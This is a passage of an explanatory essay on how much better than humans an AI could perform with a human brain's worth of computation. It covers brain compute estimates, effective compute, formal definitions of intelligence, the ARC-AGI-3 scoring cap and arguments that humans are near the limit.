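# How far AI could exceed human performance with the same amount of computation

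## The question and the quantities it compares

AI developers can improve their systems by adding hardware or by finding programs that make better use of the hardware they have. To isolate the contribution of the programs, we can imagine a machine with as much computation as one human brain and ask how much better than a human it could be. If it could be hardly any better, then superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would require very large machines, but improved software might produce superintelligence on existing hardware if the machine could be vastly better.

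The question can't be answered until four things are specified: the task, the measure of success, the humans used for comparison, and the resource that both sides have in equal amounts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an example that specifies most of them. The task is to read a randomly selected paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review about as good as an average peer reviewer's. A system that produces such a review in one minute is about ten thousand times faster than a reviewer who takes a week, but its review is no better. Any comparison of effectiveness, meaning how well a system achieves a stated goal with stated resources, therefore needs a named measure.

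The human baseline can be a typical person, an expert, the best individual, a team, or people using tools. Teams and tools also add to the computation on the human side. A hundred people working together use a hundred brains, and a meteorologist with a weather model uses a brain and a supercomputer. Carlsmith uses a generic human brain, and explicitly not a "superbrain" that could match the best human at every task at once. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a future in which AI automates AI research. It uses two baselines from that profession, the median technical employee of a leading AI company, whom it places about 1,000th in the world, and the top expert. An AI system that matched the median employee would be far better than a typical person at this work but still well short of the best.

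### Units of computation

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount, like litres, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate, like litres per minute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states, converts one to the other. A machine that runs for a day at one petaFLOP/s, or 1e15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros), performs 86,400 petaFLOP, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. For example, 1e21 is six orders of magnitude, or a million times, larger than 1e15.

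Training compute is the computation used to make a machine learning system learn, and runtime compute is the computation used each time the system runs afterwards. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 1e19 FLOP to learn how, a billion times more. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) explains that learning from one image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, and that the total for training is this amount multiplied by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

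Comparing AI with humans at equal computation requires specifying whether that means the computation used to train the system or to run it. A trained system may use less computation than a brain but have needed far more during training than a brain uses in a lifetime. However, a developer has to train a system only once and can then copy it any number of times, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

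Researchers account for better methods by using effective compute, the computation that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation required to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell by a factor of 44, according to a measurement cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A developer who used 1e18 FLOP for that training in 2019 therefore had about 4.4e19 FLOP of effective compute by the 2012 standard. In a smaller example from 2025, GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

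Effective compute grows when a company buys chips and when it improves its algorithms. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year and assume that hardware and software contribute equally, so each multiplies it by about three a year. Only the software part is a gain with the same amount of computation.

The efficiency gain from new methods also varies more than a single multiplier suggests. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using an older design, the LSTM, and its replacement, the transformer, and compared the computation each needed to reach the same prediction error. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient error target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. They estimated a factor of about 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017. An earlier estimate put the gain from better algorithms in language modelling between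 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold. A figure in effective compute therefore means little without the reference method and the scale of the measurement.

### How much a brain computes

For the human side of the comparison, Davidson and Houlden, like a good many others, rely on Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimation. He puts most weight on counting the signals between nerve cells. Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions known as synapses. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and an average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Carlsmith allows one FLOP for the effect of each spike on the receiving neuron,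 and up to a hundred in case the effect is more complicated than simple models assume:

1e14–1e15 synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOP per spike = 1e13–1e17 FLOP/s

He argues that the same range plausibly covers learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. The brain's other signalling mechanisms, many of them chemical, are mostly slower or less precise, and he guesses that they add little to the total.

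Another method starts from a task computers can already do. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People recognise roughly ten pictures a second, a pace that would take the classifier 1e10 FLOP/s. If fully human performance needs a hundred times as much, and the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. That is well within the range above, though Carlsmith calls his inputs for both assumptions "very made-up". Estimates based on the retina range much more widely, from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the retina's work the model has to reproduce and how one scales up to the whole brain. The brain's energy budget suggests a loose upper bound near 7e21 FLOP/s.

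Carlsmith judges that, given the right software, 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s and costs about $45,000 with its surrounding equipment. By the 1e15 estimate, a single chip can do as much arithmetic as a brain, but it may not have enough memory or move data fast enough, both of which Carlsmith takes for granted in his figures.

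Multiplying the rate by time gives amounts. The reviewer's week comes to about 6e20 FLOP. Thirty years are about 1e9 seconds, so thirty years of learning come to

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP,

the figure that Davidson and Houlden use for human lifetime learning. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full rate would get through it in about 28 hours. The uncertainty about the brain carries over, so the honest range is something like 1e22 to 1e26. The estimate also counts everything the brain did in those thirty years, sleep included, as learning, and it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain beforehand.

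*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s, largely because it assumes that neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, while Carlsmith uses an average of at most one. There is some case for using peak capacity rather than typical use, since chip makers also quote peak rates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports that estimates in the literature range from 1e15 to 1e17 and adopts 1e16 as a convention, noting that the question has "no canonical answer". Estimates for simulating the brain in biological detail go far higher. Among those that Carlsmith collects, a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ranges from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 1e43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

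Neuroscientists don't yet know how much of that detail matters. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of contexts.

Part of the difficulty is conceptual, so better data will not remove it. Carlsmith estimates an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks suffice but not how few a better engineer would need. The thought experiment is about that unknown gap. If some program could match a person on 1e12 FLOP/s, a machine with 1e15 would have a thousand times the computation it needed to match a person, and could use the surplus to do better. Carlsmith finds the reasons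 to expect a lower requirement, such as redundancy between neurons and evolution's inability to redesign the brain from scratch, stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom he consulted, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Both views could be right if they apply to different tasks.

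Because these estimates vary so widely, a comparison at equal computation is informative only when the difference is large. A program that beats the best humans at 1e10 FLOP/s uses less computation than any of these estimates for the brain. A program that needs 1e16 FLOP/s might be using a tenth as much computation as the brain or a thousand times as much.

### Copies, speed and better thinking

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the book's three ways in which an intellect could surpass a human one. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, but it is not necessarily faster at the tasks they can do.

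Running more copies of a program, or running it faster, takes roughly proportionally more computation. Ten copies need ten times the FLOP/s, and so does one copy at ten times the speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the two as alternatives: a company that doubles its runtime compute can run twice as many AI researchers, or give each of them twice as much serial reasoning time. The two are not equally useful. According to the reading guide, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Copies help most when the work can be divided into parts, and communication between the copies uses up some of the gain.

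Neither purchase makes each operation more productive. If hardware with the computing power of ten brains does the work of ten people, the machine has only matched humans at equal computation. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with 200,000 copies of a system that equals the best human researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast. Together they do the work of ten million such researchers. But if the work of each researcher takes a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, the company runs on 1e22 FLOP/s, and its software does exactly as much per operation as that researcher's brain.

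When an AI and a person have the same amount of computation, the AI can do better only by using each operation more effectively. That gain can be used to run more copies or to run faster. If a program does a person's work with a tenth of the operations a brain uses, one brain's worth of hardware can run ten copies of it, or one copy at ten times the speed. Extra copies count as a gain here only if they come from needing fewer operations per copy, not from adding chips.

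Many claims about superhuman AI combine several quantities, and separating them takes some arithmetic. Davidson and Houlden describe a possible path from 30,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Each of the later researchers would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The starting point is equivalent to 900,000 researchers at human speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company has about 1e21 FLOP/s to run these first researchers, or roughly a million brains' worth of computation, and that the AI is exactly as useful per operation as an expert's brain, so this initial advantage comes entirely from hardware.

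In the later stage, by contrast, the scenario adds no chips. Software improvements alone raise effective compute a millionfold, and the workforce grows to the equivalent of 3.6 billion researchers at human speed. Each would run on about 3e11 FLOP/s, less than a three-thousandth of the central estimate for a brain, and would also think better. That would be an enormous gain at equal computation, but the evidence for it is thin. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they take the conversion from effective compute into copies, speed and ability from a rough estimate by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

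## What effectiveness means, and which measures have a maximum

Copies and speed are easy to count, but better thinking has no obvious unit. The choice of unit partly determines how far a machine could exceed a person. If a scale stops at 100, for example, nobody can beat a person who scores 95 by more than 5 points. Researchers have proposed several general definitions of an effective mind, which differ on whether a best possible score exists and whether the computation a system uses affects its score.

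### Universal intelligence

The most general definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts and observes, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions, such as a game or a job. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The formula is

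Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ.

Each environment has its own ceiling on performance. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds on average, so even a perfect agent can't average more than fifty cents a round.

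K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one with 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, scores very low on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others.

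Υ adds up expected rewards, so its maximum is the score of an agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, given the weights and everything it has observed. Hutter had already described this agent, which he named AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and compares the possible futures to choose an action.

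No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires knowing which shorter candidates ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Even if the values of K were known, the search through possible futures would take far too long.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary programs can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program could store AIXI's choices for the first thousand or million steps in a table, and a longer table leaves less reward to lose afterwards. This measure therefore has no best program, because a slightly better one always exists. The tables would soon become too large for any real machine, but size does not affect the score.

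Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computation out of their definition of intelligence, calling resource limits in such a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make us think it more intelligent than the human. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity and a key goal of AI research. The thought experiment about a machine with as much computation as a human brain concerns this quantity.

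Another difficulty with the measure is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) serves as the reference. This choice can make a very large difference to how agents rank, although it hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity, because translating from one machine to another adds only a fixed number of bits.

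Leike and Hutter show this using what they call the dogmatic prior. They take any computable rule for choosing actions, even a terrible one, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description and so a large weight. A version of AIXI that uses this machine will follow the rule as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never learns that breaking it would not have ended its rewards. Measured on the original reference machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. It is also true that for any computable rule, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which that rule gets almost the highest possible score.

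Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their examples are unnatural choices, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. An attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the calculation had no solution.

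*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI can overcome a bad starting point if its designers make it explore more. This improves the agent but doesn't settle which reference machine should supply the weights for the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but objects to using Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight.

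We also don't know how humans would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that the brain, much of which handles information from the human senses, might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. Universal intelligence has a maximum in theory, but it gives no usable estimate of how far below that maximum humans would score.

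### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put the machine into the definition. Economists and philosophers traditionally call an agent perfectly rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it knows. Calculating that action takes time, however. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

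l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l in L_M

M is a machine with a particular speed and memory, and L_M is the set of programs it can run. E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average value that program l achieves in those environments when it runs on M, and "argmax" means the program with the highest average value. An agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal.

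A simplified version of their mail-sorting example shows how the machine affects the result. Suppose a sorter can read an address using one of three procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best choice is the five-second procedure, with an expected reward of 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds, so the best expected reward rises to 0.7. A programmer would achieve the same improvement on the old machine by finding a procedure that earns 0.7 within six seconds.

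Bounded optimality precisely defines "the best possible at this much computation". Let M be a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s and a specified amount of memory, and let E be a specific task. The value of l_opt, the best program for E that M can run, is then the maximum that M can achieve on the task. The headroom is that value minus the human baseline on the same task.

A ceiling of this kind must exist, because fixed hardware can run only finitely many different programs. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 67,108,864 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so the memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program has some average result against a given population of grandmasters, and because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest average.

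The argument does not show how high that largest number is. The best program for the machine might barely beat a grandmaster, or it might win nearly every game. Nobody could test all the candidates, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best one. Intelligence must have a limit on fixed hardware, but that limit could be just above the best human or far higher.

The definition also counts only the computation a program uses while it runs. The best chess program for a small machine might therefore contain a large store of positions that another computer spent years analysing. If the task is a single question, such as factoring one particular thousand-digit number, the best program just prints the answer. Finding that program may be as hard as factoring the number. The ceiling is informative only if the task varies so much that the answers won't fit in memory.

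Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. These comparisons usually ignore constant factors in speed, but a factor of a thousand would be a very large part of how far a machine could exceed human performance with the same amount of computation as a single brain.

### Learning efficiency and a capped benchmark

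Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a definition of intelligence that centers on the role of stored knowledge. A person who plays chess well learned the game using a general ability to learn, so their skill is evidence of that ability. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers or from millions of practice games. Chollet argues that, with enough prior knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any better at handling new situations.

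He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

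A given amount of experience contains only so much information, which limits how well any learner can do on a given task. Chollet believes humans are already fairly close to this limit. His core definition concerns efficiency in using data, and he treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. A learner could therefore reach the limit on this measure while using a million times as much computation as a brain.

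The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies the idea in a set of unfamiliar computer games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them: the player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it (with an even number of players, the slower of the middle two). If the baseline is h actions and an AI takes a actions, then

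level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent for that level, and one that takes twice the baseline number of actions scores 25 per cent. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, with later levels weighted more heavily, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed.

Neither a game's score nor the overall score can therefore exceed the human baseline of 100 per cent, but the score for a single level can go slightly above it. This small bonus can make up for weaker play on other levels of the same game. In a game with five levels, the maximum bonus on the fifth offsets a shortfall of 25 per cent on the third. There was no bonus until 14 April 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that the cap on each level used to be 1.0 and that the baseline was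 the second-best human.

The paper justifies the cap by noting that an AI might find a loophole that completes a 20-action level in two actions, and this one result would dominate the average. The printed formula and the text differ on the size of the bonus, because the formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a method for playing the games, uses the official scorer and gives the version above. Under that version, an AI reaches the maximum for a level with about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline, and further reductions don't raise its score.

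When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. By September the cap had begun to matter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. It took fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. R&D World reports that in the 99.9 per cent run it averaged 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level.

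At half the baseline number of actions, (h/a)² would be 4, but the level's score is capped at 1.15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an evaluator who describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity". That description fits the capped score, but the action counts show a large lead over the baseline. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 also criticizes the metric for preventing anyone from measuring superhuman performance.

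The best possible performance is the lowest average number of actions that any newcomer could achieve. For a player who already knows the rules, the limit would be the shortest winning sequence, which could be calculated wherever the foundation's testing software has mapped every reachable position. A newcomer's limit is harder to calculate because they must also use some actions to learn the rules. The score compares an AI with people rather than with either limit, so it can't show how much room remains above human performance.

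It also leaves out computation. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count, so an AI may think for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize separately reports spending of $26,000 for Astra's 62.7 per cent run and $19,000 for the 99.9 per cent run. Astra's use of fewer actions than people is evidence that people do not play these games in the fewest possible moves, but we can learn little from it about what a machine could do with the same amount of computation as a human brain.

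### Power, and people working with AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They would instead measure power, the ability to change one's environment, because they think that is what matters for society. In their view, people have gained power mainly through knowledge and tools, so an advanced AI should be compared with a person or an organisation that also uses AI.

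Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument against relying on test scores. They find that, across professions, the easier a task is to grade, the less it tends to resemble the work that matters most. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam puts more weight on knowledge of the law than on the skills lawyers use at work. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade because it has clear right answers, while preparing a legal filing requires judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about the best strategy.

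However, power is a poor measure of software. It has no agreed unit, and any maximum would depend on energy, materials, laws and other people's cooperation. If one copy of a program runs a factory and another can only answer questions, the first has much more power, although both get the same amount out of each computational operation.

A more basic problem with using the human-with-AI baseline to measure headroom is that the baseline automatically rises when AI improves. Suppose an unaided expert answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and an AI answers 99. An expert who may use the AI can submit its answers and also get 99. If the next AI gets all 100, so can the expert who has access to it. As long as people know when to defer, no AI can outperform people who have the same AI, however large its lead over unaided people. The claim that AI will never far exceed people with AI is therefore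 nearly true by definition, and it isn't evidence that humans are close to the ceiling.

The baseline is still useful for Narayanan and Kapoor's own concern, whether people can stay in control. If the AI does better alone than with a person, because the person overrules good advice or slows the work down, employers have a reason to remove the person. But measuring headroom at equal computation requires comparing the AI with people who work without it.

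### Objections to a single scale

All these definitions let us call one mind more effective than another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that general intelligence does not lie on a single scale. They accept that it is roughly the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but there are countless goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will always give a very different number.

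Changing the weights can easily change the order. Suppose an AI scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in household repairs, while a person scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, the person leads 70 to 62.5. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent, the AI leads 75.5 to 66. Leike and Hutter's result is the mathematical version of this objection, since changing the reference machine changes the weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others, sometimes within the same field. In their view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score proves how much general intelligence a system has. They add that human abilities are peculiar too. People learn languages easily but have small working memories and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

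One answer is to avoid weights and say that one mind surpasses another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. This works for a limited list of tasks, where a machine that beats the best humans at everything has a higher weighted score under any positive weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent surpasses any other across the set of all computable environments, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

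The objection therefore applies to statements such as "a hundred times more intelligent than a human", which have no clear meaning without a list of tasks and a weight for each. Claims about a particular task, such as winning at chess or predicting tomorrow's rain, are unaffected. The objection also does not rule out superintelligence, as long as we specify which tasks count.

### What "ten times better" can mean

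Even for one task and one measure of success, the size of an improvement depends on how we express it. Suppose a doctor misreads 10 per cent of a set of scans and a program misreads 1 per cent. The program makes one tenth as many errors, but it reads only 10 per cent more scans correctly.

| Scale | Doctor | Program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90% | 99% | 9 points, or 1.1 times |
| Errors | 10% | 1% | 10 times fewer |
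| Log-odds of a correct answer | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 higher |
| Computation an older program needs, if its error falls with the square root of computation | 1 unit | 100 units | 100 times |

The program is ten times better only if we count errors, which fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. By score it is 10 per cent better, at 99 per cent instead of 90. The odds of a correct answer rise from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of those odds, rise by 2.4. "Times better" has no useful meaning on the log-odds scale, because zero is just the point where right and wrong answers are equally likely. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way.

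The last row gives the gain in effective compute over an older program that is as accurate as the doctor. The gain depends on how quickly the older program's errors fall as computation grows. To cut its errors to a tenth, the older program needs ten times as much computation if errors are inversely proportional to computation, a hundred times as much if they are inversely proportional to its square root, and ten billion times as much if they are inversely proportional to its tenth root. If its errors level off at 2 per cent, no amount of computation would be enough, so the gain has no limit.

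These scales also differ in whether they have a maximum. A score can't exceed 100 per cent, so a program can beat the doctor by at most ten points. The ratio of errors and the log-odds have no maximum if errors can keep falling, to 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent, and so on. Both have a maximum if some error is irreducible, meaning that it remains because the scans do not contain enough information. If the irreducible error is 0.5 per cent, no program can make fewer than a twentieth of the doctor's errors, and the log-odds can't exceed about 5.3. In that case, the new program has removed nearly all of the avoidable error, cutting it from the doctor's 9.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a factor of 19.

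The practical value of an improvement can follow yet another scale. Consider a job with 50 steps in which any mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent. A worker who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the job about once in 200 attempts. Raising that accuracy to 99 per cent lets the worker complete it about 61 per cent of the time, so a nine-point gain per step increases the number of finished jobs more than a hundredfold.

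## The claim that humans are already near the top

Several arguments suggest that even the best possible mind would be only somewhat better than a human one. François Chollet argues that intelligence has a maximum and that people are close to it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that can be explained, so no higher kind of mind exists. Some psychologists find that mental shortcuts that look like mistakes often make good use of the brain's limited time and memory. By contrast, an argument from evolution places humans near the lowest intelligence that can build a civilisation.

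### Chollet's ball

*What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, quotes tweets from March 2026 in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio, taken from his 2019 definition, is between the skill a system acquires and the experience it needs. Chollet thinks people who imagine an AI with an IQ of 10,000 are treating intelligence like height, which can always increase. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He concedes that smart individuals are not quite at the limit yet.

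He is right about IQ. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score shows a person's rank in the population. An IQ of 300 would mean ranking first among about 10^40 people, far more than have ever lived, and we still wouldn't know how much better that person could think. As Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* notes, the psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that intelligence, in this sense, is just what the tests test.

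The ball analogy is a weaker argument, because small gains near the top of a scale can have large effects. Sphericity, a standard measure of roundness, is the surface area of a sphere with the same volume as an object, divided by the object's own surface area. A sphere scores 1 and a cube scores 0.81, so a sphere is only 24 per cent rounder than a cube, but it rolls and the cube doesn't.

We also need to know how close humans already are to the limit. Suppose the best possible learner needs 10 examples to master a task. Given that limit, a machine could outperform a person who needs 12 examples by at most a factor of 1.2, but it could outperform a person who needs 1,000 by a factor of 100.

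Hutter's measure of universal intelligence has a maximum, and his *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) discusses possible bounds on intelligence. Hector Zenil of King's College London defines superintelligence as the maximum possible intelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes it as a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and predicts whatever is predictable. Humans fall short of this by definition, but how far short is unknown.

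Some evidence suggests that people learn efficiently. When the AI researcher Yann LeCun disputed Elon Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived, he pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). But those 20 hours are a tiny part of the experience that goes into driving, because a 17-year-old has already spent about 100,000 waking hours learning to see, move and guess what other people will do.

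People are also much less efficient at some problems than at others that look almost identical. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blogger's commentary on Chollet's 2019 paper, gives the example that humans are good at finding the shortest path and terrible at finding the longest. The two tasks differ only in whether the solver is trying to minimize or maximize the path's length. The difference in ability may be because our ancestors often had a reason to take the shortest route and hardly ever had a reason to take the longest.

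Towell makes this a general objection in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet. He accepts that people are close to the limit in learning from few examples, but only for the kinds of problem that evolution prepared them for. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method is best on every possible problem. The theorem supports him less than he claims, because it covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, and so doesn't prove that people are bad at any problem they actually face. The longest-path example is better evidence for his objection.

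### Speed, memory and tools

Chollet expects machines to have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he counts these separately from intelligence. For a comparison at equal computation, this separation matters more than his ball analogy, because his ratio for intelligence leaves out how many operations a learner uses. Humans could therefore be at the limit of that ratio and still perform far below what their amount of computation allows.

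Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence. If a society lived inside a computer and someone doubled the computer's speed, an outside observer would see everything happen twice as fast, but the inhabitants would notice no change.

Chollet adds that people can mostly get the same advantages from tools. Towell replies that a notebook stores information but does not let anyone think about more of it at once. He says people can consciously relate about seven items at a time. Someone could write down all the variables in a 500-variable problem, but there would be about 1.5e15 groups of seven to consider, and a pattern involving all 500 might not show up in any of them.

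His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The shape depends on how the protein's many parts act on one another at the same time. Researchers worked on the problem with supercomputers for decades before AlphaFold largely solved it.

This shows that people can't do the task in their heads or with a notebook, and so are far below the best possible performance on it. But people built AlphaFold, and it learned from protein structures that people had determined in laboratories. If AlphaFold counts as one of their tools, Chollet's reply has the same weakness as comparing AI with people who use AI.

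The limit of seven also applies only to conscious reasoning. Towell himself describes a second, mostly unconscious system that lets people recognise faces and catch balls by processing a great deal of information in parallel. The brain can clearly combine thousands of signals, but people can't choose to apply that ability to proteins.

Smith suggests a more limited version of Chollet's claim, that people may be close to the theoretical limit in a few activities, such as finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements and putting them into words. AI could then become far better than people at mathematics but never much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film. This is more plausible than a single limit for all thinking, because the limit can differ from task to task. However, Smith presents it as a possibility and has no measurement of the limit for film recommendations.

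### Minds that can understand anything

Deutsch's argument, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), starts from the universality of computers. Any computer beyond a fairly low level of complexity can run any program that a supercomputer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Adding hardware makes it faster but doesn't let it compute anything new in principle.

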